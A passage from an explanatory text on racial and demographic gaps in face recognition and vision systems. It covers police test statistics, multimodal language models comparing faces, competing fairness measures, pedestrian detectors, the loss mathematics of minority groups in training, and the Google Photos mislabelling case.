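A ratio between two groups' error rates does not reveal how often either group suffers an error. The UK search test illustrates this if its results are converted into rates for single comparisons. Suppose that false matches for Black women come only from the 30,000 or so pictures of other Black women, and that the comparisons are independent. A false positive rate of 9.9% per search then corresponds to a false match rate of

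1 − (1 − 0.099)^(1/30,000) ≈ 0.0000035,

or about 1 in 290,000. For Black men, the 0.4% rate corresponds to about 1 in 7.5 million. Either figure would look negligible for a phone lock, which makes one comparison at a time, and the ratio of about 26 between them would hardly matter to the phone's owner. In a search of a large database, the same two figures mean that one search in ten goes wrong for Black women and one in 250 for Black men.

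Live face recognition has low false positive rates for a different reason. Street cameras compare passers-by with a fairly short watchlist, and the operator chooses a strict threshold. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's cameras in 2024–25 were correct, and gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%. Ten false alerts at that rate imply roughly 3.3 million scanned faces. If one group made up a tenth of those faces and accounted for five of the ten false alerts, its members would be nine times as likely as other people to trigger a false alert, but the chance for each would still be only about 1 in 67,000.

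Such low rates also make gaps hard to measure. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), test subjects walked past police cameras among the crowds on London streets. At a threshold of 55 and with 18,000 faces on the watchlist, about 1 in 5,700 passes by somebody not on the list set off a false alert. Even when the laboratory expanded the watchlist to 180,000, false alerts affected only three subjects: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. White people were 42% of the subjects, so even if false alerts were equally likely for every race, there would be about a one in five chance that none of the three people affected was white.

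At a threshold of 50, the system gave enough false alerts for the difference between groups to be statistically significant. At least one group had more than 1 false alert per 1,000 passes, the limit suggested in police guidance for most deployments. The laboratory judged the algorithm equitable at 55 but not at 50. Finding no significant difference at a strict threshold may therefore mean only that errors were rare, and a looser threshold can reveal that the algorithm's scores do differ between groups.

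### Language models that compare faces

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, offer a newer way to verify faces, though most are not trained specifically to tell people apart. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) gave nine openly available models pairs of photographs and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each pair was to show the same person. They dropped one model because it only ever gave one of two scores.

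They summarised accuracy with the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%. The table shows results for four of the eight remaining models on two standard test sets, IJB-C and RFW.

| Model | Test set | All | African | Caucasian | East Asian | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
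| FaceLLM-8B | IJB-C | 5.1% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | IJB-C | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9.1% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Valley2 | IJB-C | 16.2% | 16.0% | 15.3% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Ovis1.5 | IJB-C | 30.9% | 32.7% | 30.4% | 31.3% | 32.7% |
| FaceLLM-8B | RFW | 29.5% | 35.3% | 27.9% | 21.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | RFW | 34.4% | 39.6% | 34.6% | 24.4% | 34.1% |
| Valley2 | RFW | 39.7% | 45.9% | 40.4% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
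| Ovis1.5 | RFW | 49.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 45.1% | 49.6% |

FaceLLM-8B performed best of the eight models and is the only one with additional training on faces. All eight did worse on RFW than on IJB-C, partly because IJB-C has more pictures of each person and the researchers averaged the scores across those pictures.

Which group had the highest error rate depended on the test set. Caucasian faces had the highest in five of the eight models on IJB-C, while African faces had the highest in all eight on RFW. If a shortage of training images were the only cause, White faces should have had the lowest error rates, because they dominate most of the collections that researchers have counted. They did in only two models on IJB-C and in none on RFW, where East Asian faces usually had the lowest. This is weak evidence against that explanation, since the study does not establish the racial mix of each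 model's training images, and one group's test pairs may be harder than another's.

The group figures also use a separate threshold for each group, the practice NIST criticises. When Öztürk and colleagues applied one threshold to everyone on RFW, FaceLLM-8B's false match rate was roughly 61% in the worst-off group, 4.8 times the rate of roughly 13% in the best-off group. The models are small by current standards, with 2 to 8 billion weights, and the researchers tried only one wording of the question. None of the models approached the accuracy of a dedicated face recognition system, so their gaps matter mainly as a warning against using a general chatbot for this job.

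### Why fairness measures disagree

Testers often compress the error rates of several groups into one number. If the groups' false match rates are e₁ to e_K, three common choices are

difference = highest e − lowest e,

ratio = highest e / lowest e,

Gini coefficient = (sum of |eᵢ − eⱼ| over all i and j) / (2K × sum of all e).

The difference, the ratio and the Gini coefficient all measure inequality between groups, but only the difference depends on how common errors are overall. Tripling every group's error rate triples the difference and leaves the other two unchanged.

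The same accuracy gap can look trivial or large depending on how it is measured. Suppose a system has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000,000 for another. The difference is only about 0.01 percentage points, but the ratio is 100, and the Gini coefficient is 0.49, close to its maximum of 0.5 for two groups. NIST's tables also divide the worst rate by an average. This gives about 2 with the ordinary average and 10 with the geometric average, which is the square root of the two rates multiplied together.

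A change that improves one measure can worsen another. In the UK test of the Cognitec software, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cut the difference between Black and White people's false positive rates from 39 percentage points to 5.5, but raised the ratio of the two rates from 4.4 to about 138. The second ratio is very unreliable because the White rate of 0.04% has a standard error as large as itself. At 0.85 the White rate is zero, so the ratio is undefined. Few people would prefer the 0.70 threshold for its lower ratio, because at that threshold half the searches for Black people who are not in the database return a false match.

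The measures can also rank systems in nearly opposite orders. These are results by race for four of the multimodal models on IJB-C, at each model's equal-error threshold, with each model's rank among all eight in brackets:

| Model | Equal error rate | Difference | Ratio | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | 2.0 points (1st) | 1.53 (4th) | 0.092 (5th) |
| Idefics3-8B | 11.2% | 3.3 points (2nd) | 1.40 (2nd) | 0.064 (2nd) |
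| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.5% | 5.7 points (4th) | 2.38 (8th) | 0.167 (8th) |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.7% | 10.3 points (7th) | 1.35 (1st) | 0.059 (1st) |

Qwen2-VL-2B, which gets about a third of all decisions wrong, is the fairest model by ratio and by Gini coefficient but the second least fair by difference. A system that can barely tell people apart tends to make errors at similar rates in every group, so it scores well on relative measures of fairness. On RFW, Ovis1.5 had by far the best Gini coefficient (0.020) with accuracy close to chance, while the most accurate model, FaceLLM-8B, had the worst (0.293).

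Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that also found no single measure reliable. The 2024 international standard on the subject requires testers to report differences and ratios for each group but does not prescribe an overall score. Buyers are better served by each group's error rates at the threshold the system will use, along with the number of people behind each rate. They can then judge whether a large ratio involves a common error or a very rare one.

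### Pedestrians

Researchers have found gaps by skin tone in systems that do not focus on faces, including dermatology classifiers and pedestrian detectors for driverless cars. In the pedestrian study, researchers counted how many people in a training set belonged to each group, then changed each group's weight in the loss.

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) used BDD100K, a set of images taken from cars in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. The researchers kept only people who filled at least 10,000 pixels, since skin tone was too hard to judge in smaller pictures. For the training images, three paid annotators sorted each person into Fitzpatrick types I–III (lighter) or IV–VI (darker), and at least two had to agree. This gave 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, or about 3.5 to 1. The researchers labelled the separate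 test images themselves and found 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

A detector has to draw a box around each person, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the box a human drew. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box of the right size that sits a fifth of its width too far to one side has an overlap of 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%. It would pass a test that requires 50% overlap but fail one that requires 75%. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100% and falls when the detector misses people or draws boxes where nobody is.

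Wilson and colleagues first tested eight detectors that other researchers had trained on MS COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs. On the strict test, the detectors averaged 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people, and all eight did better on the lighter-skinned group. On the lenient test, the averages were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors detected people in both groups almost equally well but placed the boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. A badly placed box could give a car the wrong position for a pedestrian, but these results do not show that cars cannot detect dark-skinned pedestrians.

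These eight detectors were trained on MS COCO, so the 3.5 to 1 ratio in BDD100K cannot explain their gap. A detector that Wilson and colleagues trained on BDD100K scored 59.8% and 53.5% on the strict test, a gap of 6.3 points. A detector of the same design trained on MS COCO had a gap of 9.5 points.

The researchers then checked whether darker-skinned people appeared in harder pictures, either because other people or objects hid them more often or because the pictures were darker. When the researchers removed everyone who was partly hidden, the average gap for the eight detectors rose slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5 points. In daytime pictures alone, the detector trained on BDD100K still had a gap of 5.5 points. At night the gap reversed, with 53.2% for darker-skinned people and 41.7% for lighter-skinned people, but the night pictures included only 15 darker-skinned people.

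The study's main weakness is its small test set. The researchers calculated that a score from 100 people could be off by as much as 17 points, and that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. As a second test, they ran the eight MS COCO detectors on the larger BDD100K training set, which was new to those detectors. The gap on the strict test disappeared, with scores of 62.0% for lighter-skinned and 62.2% for darker-skinned people. When the researchers removed partly hidden people, the scores were 68.6% and 65.1%, a gap less than a third the size of the eleven-point gap in the smaller set. A gap of a few points seems more credible than one of eleven, but it depends on an exclusion that the researchers decided on after seeing the first result.

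The last experiment concerned the loss. A group with 3.5 times as many examples can have up to 3.5 times as much influence on the average loss, so Wilson and colleagues tried reweighting, which gives minority-group examples a larger weight in that average. They trained the detector ten times at each of several weights for darker-skinned people. The average results on the strict test were:

| Weight on darker-skinned people | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned | Gap |
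|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 59.8% | 53.5% | 6.3 points |
| 2 | 60.8% | 55.7% | 5.1 points |
| 3 | 63.4% | 58.3% | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 63.0% | 57.3% | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 62.1% | 56.3% | 5.8 points |

A weight of 3 raised the score for darker-skinned people by almost 5 points, nearly to the level for lighter-skinned people under ordinary training. But the score for lighter-skinned people rose too, and the gap shrank by only about a point, less than the scores typically varied between training runs. Both scores may have risen because the extra weight made the detector focus more on people in general, rather than on the cars, signs and background that fill most of a street scene.

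Wilson and colleagues point out that "too little data" can mean two things. The network has less information about what members of a scarce group look like, and the group counts for less in the average loss. Reweighting changes only how much the group counts. With a ratio of 3.5 to 1, giving the smaller group a weight of 3 comes close to equalising the two groups' influence, so most of the gap should have closed if unequal influence were the main cause. The test was incomplete because the weights applied only to the part of the detector that classifies and adjusts boxes, not to the part that proposes where to look.

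## Why minority-group errors barely change the average loss

Reweighting in the pedestrian study rests on the idea that a scarce group has little influence on the average loss. This idea has three versions. The weakest is only that the minority's errors count in proportion to its group share, p. The second adds that closing an accuracy gap would hardly lower the overall error rate. The strongest is that training gains almost nothing by adapting a network to the minority, because the gain shrinks with the square of p. The first two are simple arithmetic and hold for any classifier, but the third depends on conditions that large neural networks may not meet.

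### What closing a gap is worth

Let M be the average loss on majority images and m the average loss on minority images. The average loss over the whole collection is then

L = (1 − p)M + pm,

and its gradient mixes the two groups' gradients in the same proportions. At p = 0.05, the majority counts 19 times as much as the minority. If a change to the network lowers m by 0.19 but raises M by 0.01, L stays where it was.

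The same arithmetic applies to error rates. If a classifier mislabels 10% of minority images and 2% of majority images, and p is again 5%, its overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%. Closing the gap completely would lower the overall rate to 2.0%, a drop equal to p times the excess error, or 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 percentage points. On a test set of 1,000 images, an error rate of 2.4% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so developers who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss the improvement.

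This doesn't explain why the gap would persist through training. In the example, the minority supplies 5% of the images but 21% of the errors. Misclassified images contribute most of the gradient late in training, so the minority's share of it grows as the majority's errors become rare. If the network could correct the minority's excess errors without harming the majority, the overall error rate would fall by a sixth, and nothing in the formula would prevent training from making that correction. A lasting gap needs some further cause, such as the two groups requiring different values for the same weights.

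### When both groups depend on the same weights

The cost of such a conflict is easiest to see from the majority-only model, which is the model that training would produce without the minority's examples. Its weights, θ₀, minimise M, so M has no slope there. If the weights now change by a small amount d, M rises with the square of the change:

M(θ₀ + d) ≈ M(θ₀) + ½ d·Hd.

Here H is the curvature of M, a table of numbers that gives how quickly each slope of M changes as each weight changes. The minority's images had no influence on θ₀, so m usually does have a slope there. If g is its gradient, m changes in proportion to d:

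m(θ₀ + d) ≈ m(θ₀) + g·d.

Together these give

L ≈ L(θ₀) + p g·d + ½(1 − p) d·Hd.

For a very small move towards the minority, the benefit outweighs the cost, because the benefit is proportional to the move and the cost to its square. The balance tips soon afterwards. L is lowest at

d = −(p / (1 − p)) H⁻¹g,

where it is lower than at the majority-only model by

p² / (2(1 − p)) × g·H⁻¹g.

The inverse curvature, H⁻¹, is small in directions where M rises steeply and large where M is nearly flat. The change in average loss contains two factors of p, one from the minority's share of the average and the other because the best move is proportional to p. This makes the change second-order, meaning that it is a product of two small quantities.

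For a model with a single weight θ, let M = θ²/2 and m = (θ − 1)²/2, so that the majority does best at θ = 0 and the minority at θ = 1. The weight might set how much contrast the network needs to detect the edge of an eye, if light and dark skin call for different values. The average loss is lowest at θ = p, a gain of exactly p²/2 over the majority-only model. The gain is 0.125 at p = 0.5 and 0.00125 at p = 0.05, so a tenfold cut in the group share cuts the gain a hundredfold. The general formula gives 0.00132 at p = 0.05 because it leaves out the curvature of m. At p = 0.5 it gives twice the true gain, so it is only useful for small shares.

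At p = 0.05, the minority's own loss falls from 0.5 to 0.451 and stays there however long training lasts. The minority then accounts for 95% of the remaining average loss, but training cannot reduce that average because any further move towards θ = 1 adds more to the majority's part than it takes from the minority's. Moving the shared weights towards the minority lowers the average loss by only a second-order amount, proportional to p², while the minority's remaining errors contribute a first-order amount, proportional to p.

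### Weights that only the minority needs

The derivation assumes that M rises noticeably when the weights move in the direction that suits the minority. A network with millions of weights may have some that the majority hardly uses. To allow for this in the example, let M = hθ²/2, where h sets how steeply the majority's loss rises, and leave m as it was. The weight then settles at p / ((1 − p)h + p), and the gain over θ = 0 is p² / (2((1 − p)h + p)). For a group share of 5%, the results are:

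| Steepness of majority's loss (h) | Where the weight settles | Minority's remaining loss | Fall in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.451 | 0.00125 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.215 | 0.0086 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.013 | 0.0210 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0250 |

The gain is second-order, about p²/(2h), when h is much larger than p. It becomes first-order, about p/2, when h is much smaller than p, and the minority then gets nearly the model that would suit it best. The transition occurs around h = p. Whether minority errors are second-order therefore depends on how much the majority relies on the weights that the minority needs changed.

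Even when a minority group has weights of its own, the model learns them more slowly. Only minority images contribute to the gradient for these weights, and averaging the loss multiplies that contribution by p, the minority's share of the training images, so each training step moves the weights only a short way. Suppose one weight affects only the majority's loss and another only the minority's, and each loss is θ²/2, where θ is the weight's distance from its ideal value. With a step size of 0.01 and p = 0.05, gradient descent takes about 240 steps to cover 90% of the distance to the ideal value for the majority's weight and about 4,600 steps for the minority's. At p = 0.01, the minority's weight takes about 23,000 steps.

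By contrast, a weight that both groups share in the original example moves 90% of the way from the majority's ideal value to the compromise at θ = 0.05 in about 230 steps, then stays there. Longer training therefore doesn't help a minority whose ideal value for a shared weight conflicts with the majority's, though it does help one that has weights of its own.

Research on memorisation suggests that networks adapt to rare kinds of image without losing much accuracy on the rest. Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that the images under one label form many subpopulations, most of them rare. Photographs of buses, for example, show different parts of the bus. A training set will contain a single example of some subpopulations and none of others, and a network may have to memorise the single example to classify similar test images correctly. Feldman and Zhang found in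 *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) that such memorisation improves test accuracy on several standard benchmarks. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), concludes that leaving out a rare subpopulation lowers accuracy on the test images that depend on it but not on unrelated ones.

That pattern fits the first-order case. But a racial group is far broader than a subpopulation with one or two examples, and its faces share most of their features with other faces. The classifier therefore likely uses some of the same weights for both.

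### A general theorem and its main condition

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, proved a version of the shared-weights result that does not require simple quadratic losses. They split the average loss into a majority part and a minority part, which correspond to (1 − p)M and pm. Let τ, which is proportional to p, be the largest possible slope or curvature of the minority part. Let δ be a lower limit on the majority part's curvature in every direction, wherever that part is nearly level.

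If τ is small enough (below δ/8, among other limits), each point where the majority part of the loss has zero gradient is paired with exactly one point where the full loss has zero gradient, at most 4τ/δ away. Gradient descent stops at points with zero gradient, so these are the models that training can produce. Bachoc and colleagues call the majority-only model "stereotypical" and the paired full-loss model "representative".

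The theorem's limit on distance also implies a limit on the change in loss. At a majority-only minimum, the slope of the full loss is at most τ, because the majority part has no slope there. The nearby minimum of the full loss is at most 4τ/δ away, so moving to it lowers the full loss by at most 4τ²/δ. This limit again shrinks with the square of the minority group's share.

Bachoc and colleagues also show that outside a small region around each majority-only solution, a gradient step that lowers the average loss also lowers the majority's loss. A network that starts from random weights will almost certainly begin outside these regions, so it learns the majority from the start. The minority's loss is not guaranteed to fall, and for linear regression they prove that the region where a step on the average loss raises it can be large.

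The condition on δ is the one most likely to fail. It excludes flat directions, in which a network can improve on the minority without getting worse on the majority. Bachoc and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that almost any small penalty on the size of the weights removes perfectly flat directions. But a small penalty gives a small δ, and the theorem then covers only an even smaller minority. For instance, if the penalty supplied a curvature of 0.0005 in some direction, τ would have to be below about 0.00006. Bachoc and colleagues also trained their own image networks without such a penalty.

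One of their experiments suggests that real networks can escape the second-order case. They first trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on photographs of trucks alone, then continued training on trucks and cars together, with cars making up about 3% of the photographs. The network needed 469 epochs, or passes through the training data, to get from the majority-only model to its partner, although the weights changed by only 0.6% of their overall size.

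A network that has seen only trucks presumably labels every car as a truck. Yet in a run with this kind of start, accuracy on the training images of cars passed 99% after 600 epochs. Training removed nearly all of the minority's errors, which was a first-order gain, but it took a long time. A network that started from random weights reached the same accuracy on cars in 140 epochs. Its overall accuracy reached 99% after only 100 epochs, when the loss on cars was still much higher. A developer who stopped there would have had a good overall score but a worse model for the minority.

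### How far the minority lags behind

A scarce group fares worst at the start of training. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022) trained a network on two classes, one with 60 times as many examples as the other. Within the first epoch, the network recognised every example of the common class, while its accuracy on the rare class dropped to zero. It began to learn the rare class only after the common class's gradient had become small.

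They also derived the condition for a small step to lower the loss of both classes. If α is the angle between the two classes' gradients and C is the length of the majority's gradient divided by the minority's, the condition is

1 + C × cos α > 0.

When the two groups' gradients are equally strong, C is 1, and the minority's loss falls at first unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If the minority supplies 5% of the examples and the average example's gradient is equally strong in both groups, C is 19, and the angle between the gradients has to be below about 93° for the minority's loss to fall. Even a mild conflict between the groups then makes that loss rise at first. At extreme imbalance, some of the minority's disadvantage can become permanent, as in minority collapse, where a network's outputs for different rare classes become identical.

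Part of this early neglect occurs because networks first learn the single answer that works best across all inputs, as *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) describes. In the paper's exact solution for a simple network with two examples, one appearing twice as often as the other, the early predictions lean heavily towards the common one. This makes early predictions less accurate for rare labels. It wouldn't disadvantage a racial group whose members had the same mix of labels as everyone else, because the same constant answer would be best for both groups.

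Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with ten classes and 5,000 training images in each. They removed most of the car images and kept all the images in the other nine classes. They then recorded when a network reached 90% accuracy on the training images overall and how much longer it took to reach 90% on cars. A delay of 292% means that if the network reached 90% overall at epoch 10, it reached 90% on cars at about epoch 39.

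| Images of cars | Group share | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11% | 450% | 292% | 157% | 145% |
| 500 | 1.1% | 275% | 164% | 86% | 90% |
| 1,500 | 3.2% | 166% | 113% | 68% | 64% |
| 4,000 | 8.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The networks are ordered from smallest (left) to largest (right), and the larger ones mostly had shorter delays. With ten classes, an equal share would be 10%, and a drop to 8.2% caused no delay. The delay also depends on the accuracy target. When Bachoc and colleagues required 99% accuracy instead of 90%, the delay for ResNet-18 with 50 cars fell from 292% to 61%, because overall accuracy also took much longer to reach the target.

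These delays are far shorter than the simplest version of the theory predicts. If cars had their own weights, a class with a hundredth as many images should take roughly a hundred times as long to learn, but ResNet-18 took only about four times as long. Cars share wheels, windows and straight edges with trucks, so the network probably learned most of the features it needed from other classes. Cars also supply a growing share of the gradient as errors on the other classes become rare. Both reasons should apply to faces too, so a group share of 5% or 10% probably would not delay learning for very long.

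The method that turns gradients into steps also affects the delay. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, compared ordinary gradient descent on random batches with AdamW and Muon, two widely used methods that rescale the steps. They calculated upper limits on how long idealised versions of each method could spend in the early phase when every step favours the majority. As the minority group's share p shrinks, the limit grows as 1/p² for gradient descent but only as 1/p for AdamW and Muon. These upper limits do not prove that a rescaled method is always faster.

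On CIFAR-10 with few cars, the three methods had these average training accuracies over the first 30 iterations:

| Method | Cars | Other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 86.0% | 92.9% | 6.9 points |
| AdamW | 91.8% | 95.5% | 3.6 points |
| Muon | 96.5% | 98.4% | 1.9 points |

All three passed 99% on both groups after iteration 40, so the choice of method affected only how soon the gap closed. In the earlier study, however, AdamW had a longer relative delay than ordinary gradient descent (465% against 292% for ResNet-18 with 50 cars). These findings are compatible because AdamW often reaches the overall target sooner, and a larger percentage of a shorter time can still be fewer epochs.

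None of these experiments used racial data, and in most of them the minority was a rare label. Members of a racial group, by contrast, are usually spread across all the labels, as Black women and Black men are in a gender classifier. Two of the experiments come closer to this. In one, Bachoc and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell highways from rivers in satellite pictures, with bluish pictures as the minority, at about 3%. The delay at the 90% target was 45%, compared with 113% for cars at a similar share. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, and rivers may well be bluer than highways.

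Lezane and colleagues trained a network on map data to separate lodgepole pine forest from all other forest. Aspen made up 1.6% of the data and had no label of its own. Early in training with ordinary gradient descent, the network was 51.4% accurate on aspen, little better than guessing between two labels, and 88.3% accurate on the rest. With AdamW, it was 63.9% accurate on aspen and 91.0% on the rest. A network can therefore be much less accurate on a scarce group even when the labels are balanced.

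### When the network fits every training image

Large networks can often label their whole training set correctly. If the loss reaches zero on every training image, M and m are both zero, and the slope is zero for both groups. The groups then no longer conflict over shared weights, and there is no training gap. Any gap on new images must come from generalisation, which is how well a network's performance on its training images carries over to others.

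A classifier can generalise worse to a scarce group because the group's few images constrain the weights less. Many different settings of the weights fit the training set perfectly. Images of a large, varied group rule out most of the settings that would misclassify its other members, while images of a small group rule out fewer. The remaining settings all have zero training loss, so the loss can't be used to choose between them.

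*On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in 30 two-class datasets of tables rather than images. In most of them, the network first labelled nearly everything as the common class. It later fitted both classes in the training data almost perfectly, but generally did worse on the rare class in new data. The gap tended to be larger in more imbalanced datasets.

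One exception was a dataset with a ratio of 110 to 1, where the network learned both classes at the same rate and generalised well on both because they hardly overlapped. Another dataset had a ratio of 111 to 1 but more than 1,290 examples of the rare class, which the network learned more slowly but never neglected completely. In a dataset with a ratio of just 36 to 1 but only seven rare examples out of 281, the network did neglect the rare examples at first.

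So the number of minority images matters as well as their share. Doubling every group's images doesn't change the minority's share, p, or its weight in the average loss, but it gives the network twice as many minority images to generalise from. If a racial gap shrinks when a dataset grows without changing its mix, having too few minority images is a better explanation for the gap than the minority's small share of the loss.

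A further experiment by Bachoc and colleagues shows how far training accuracy can mislead. They used XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, to predict from US census data whether a person has a high income. The minority was women with high incomes, about 3% of the training data. As the program added trees, its accuracy changed as follows:

| | Minority, training | Minority, new data | Majority, training | Majority, new data |
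|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest training | 55.3% | 52.6% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| Longest training | 85.3% | 59.6% | 94.2% | 86.8% |

Longer training cut the gap from 34 points to 9 on the training data, but only from 35 to 27 on new data. Most of what the model learned about these women did not apply to others in the group. The comparison exaggerates the problem a little because the group includes only women with high incomes, so every error on it is a failure to predict a high income.

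Most of the other delays that Bachoc and colleagues report are also in training accuracy, though their curves for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 show accuracy on cars catching up late on test images as well. They advise training larger networks for longer, but their evidence supports this more strongly as a way to close the training gap than the gap that users experience. Outsiders don't know the training error rates of the commercial face systems that NIST tested, so they can't tell whether those systems fail to fit scarce groups or fit them but fail to generalise.

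### Offensive errors count the same as harmless ones

The discussion so far has treated all errors as equal. The loss does too, which is a problem even when a group is well represented. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a young software engineer in Brooklyn, found a folder labelled "gorillas" in the new Google Photos service, which sorted users' pictures automatically. According to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?* (2021), the folder held more than 80 photographs of a Black friend at a concert. BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reports that Google said it was "appalled".

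If a network gives the correct label "person" a probability of 0.1, the usual loss is 2.30 whether the other 0.9 goes to "aeroplane" or to "gorilla". In a collection of a million training photographs, 80 such errors would add less than 0.0002 to the average loss. Giving each group an equal share of the photographs would not change that figure, because the loss does not measure what a wrong label means to the person pictured.

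The cause of the Google error is less certain. Two former employees blamed a lack of photographs of Black people in the training data and said that too few staff had tried the feature before its release. Their account appears in The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. At the time of the error, Google's Yonatan Zunger gave other reasons. NDTV quotes him on obscured faces and the "different contrast processing needed for different skin tones and lighting". He added that the software had previously tagged people of all races as dogs. Google has not published an experiment that separates these causes, so the case is weak evidence about training skew.

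In principle a developer could give each kind of confusion its own cost. If q₁ to q_K are the probabilities that a network gives to K labels, and cₖ is the harm of applying label k to a particular photograph, training could reduce

c₁q₁ + c₂q₂ + … + c_K q_K

instead of the ordinary loss. With a cost of 1 for "aeroplane" and 1,000 for "gorilla", a 1% probability of "gorilla" on a photograph of a person would count ten times as much as a certain "aeroplane". But somebody has to think of the offensive confusions beforehand and decide how bad each one is. A writer at the technology site Hackaday considers an infinite cost for racial insults and observes that Google in effect chose one when it stopped using the label.

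Google confirmed to Wired that it had blocked the words "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". Eight years after the incident, the app still could not find gorillas. Blocking words prevents only the mistakes that someone has already noticed. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a 2020 test in which Google's image-labelling service returned the label "gun" for an image of a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer.

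## How skin tone is learned while differences within the minority are lost

An embedding is much shorter than the list of pixels it replaces, so a network can keep only some of the differences between images. The composition of the training data affects which ones it keeps. A common explanation of racial bias is that a network learns to detect dark skin but not the features that distinguish one dark-skinned person from another. Principal component analysis shows, with very little mathematics, how this can happen.

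### Three numbers for a face

A principal component is a direction along which a set of images varies. Components are ranked by variance, the average squared distance from the mean along each direction. A model that keeps only the first few components loses less variance than if it kept the same number of any other directions.

Suppose that three numbers describe every face. One is skin tone, and the two groups' averages differ by 3 units. Another is a trait that varies only among majority faces, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the last is a trait that varies in the same way but only among minority faces. If p is the minority's group share, the variances over the whole collection are

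skin tone: p(1 − p) × 3²,

within the majority: 1 − p,

within the minority: p.

| Group share | Skin tone | Within the majority | Within the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 1.44 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When the minority makes up 5% of the faces, a model that keeps two components keeps skin tone and the majority's trait. Every minority face gets the same two numbers, so the model can identify a face as belonging to the minority but cannot distinguish one minority face from another. Losing these differences raises the average squared error by only 0.05.

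In this example, skew weakens the skin-tone component, contrary to the common claim that skewed data makes a network concentrate on skin colour. The component's variance falls from 2.25 at equal shares to 0.43 when the minority's share is 5%. This moves it from first place to second, because skin tone carries more variance than the majority's trait only when the minority's share is above one ninth. Skew weakens the minority's own trait even more, by a factor of ten, so a model with too little room for every component loses that trait first.

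The number of components a model can keep matters as much as the skew in its training data. A model that keeps all three loses nothing, whatever each group's share of the data, but one that keeps only two loses something even when the shares are equal, because the two groups' traits then tie for second place. This is another form of the earlier conflict over shared weights, with a limited number of components in place of a single weight.

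Real faces vary in many ways. Consider a case where the minority makes up 5% of the training data and each group has a long series of its own traits, with the k-th trait having variance 1/k. A model with 20 components then uses 19 for the majority's traits and one for the minority's. If the variances fall off faster, as 1/k², the split is 17 to 3. Traits that vary in both groups, such as jaw width, reduce the loss because the majority's faces are enough to keep them in the model.

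In this example, two minority strangers get identical numbers, so a verification system would falsely match them. False non-matches would not increase, because two photographs of the same minority person also get identical numbers. NIST found a similar pattern in mugshots, with more false matches for Black Americans than for White Americans but few false non-matches. This pattern could have other causes, since anything that raises all the similarity scores within a group would produce it.

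### Ninety-five faces of one race and five of another

People tend to recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races, a pattern called the other-race effect. One explanation is that people learn which features to use from the faces they meet most. In *Simulating the "other-race effect" as a problem in perceptual learning*, O'Toole, Deffenbacher and colleagues (1991) tested whether a simple network trained on photographs would show a similar effect if most of the faces belonged to one race.

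The study used 319 photographs of young Caucasian and Japanese adults, none with glasses or facial hair. The researchers aligned the eyes, cropped out clothing and turned each picture into a list of 33,975 numbers. The network learned to reproduce the faces it was given, which is mathematically equivalent to finding their principal components. One version trained on 95 Caucasian and five Japanese faces, and another on 95 Japanese and five Caucasian faces.

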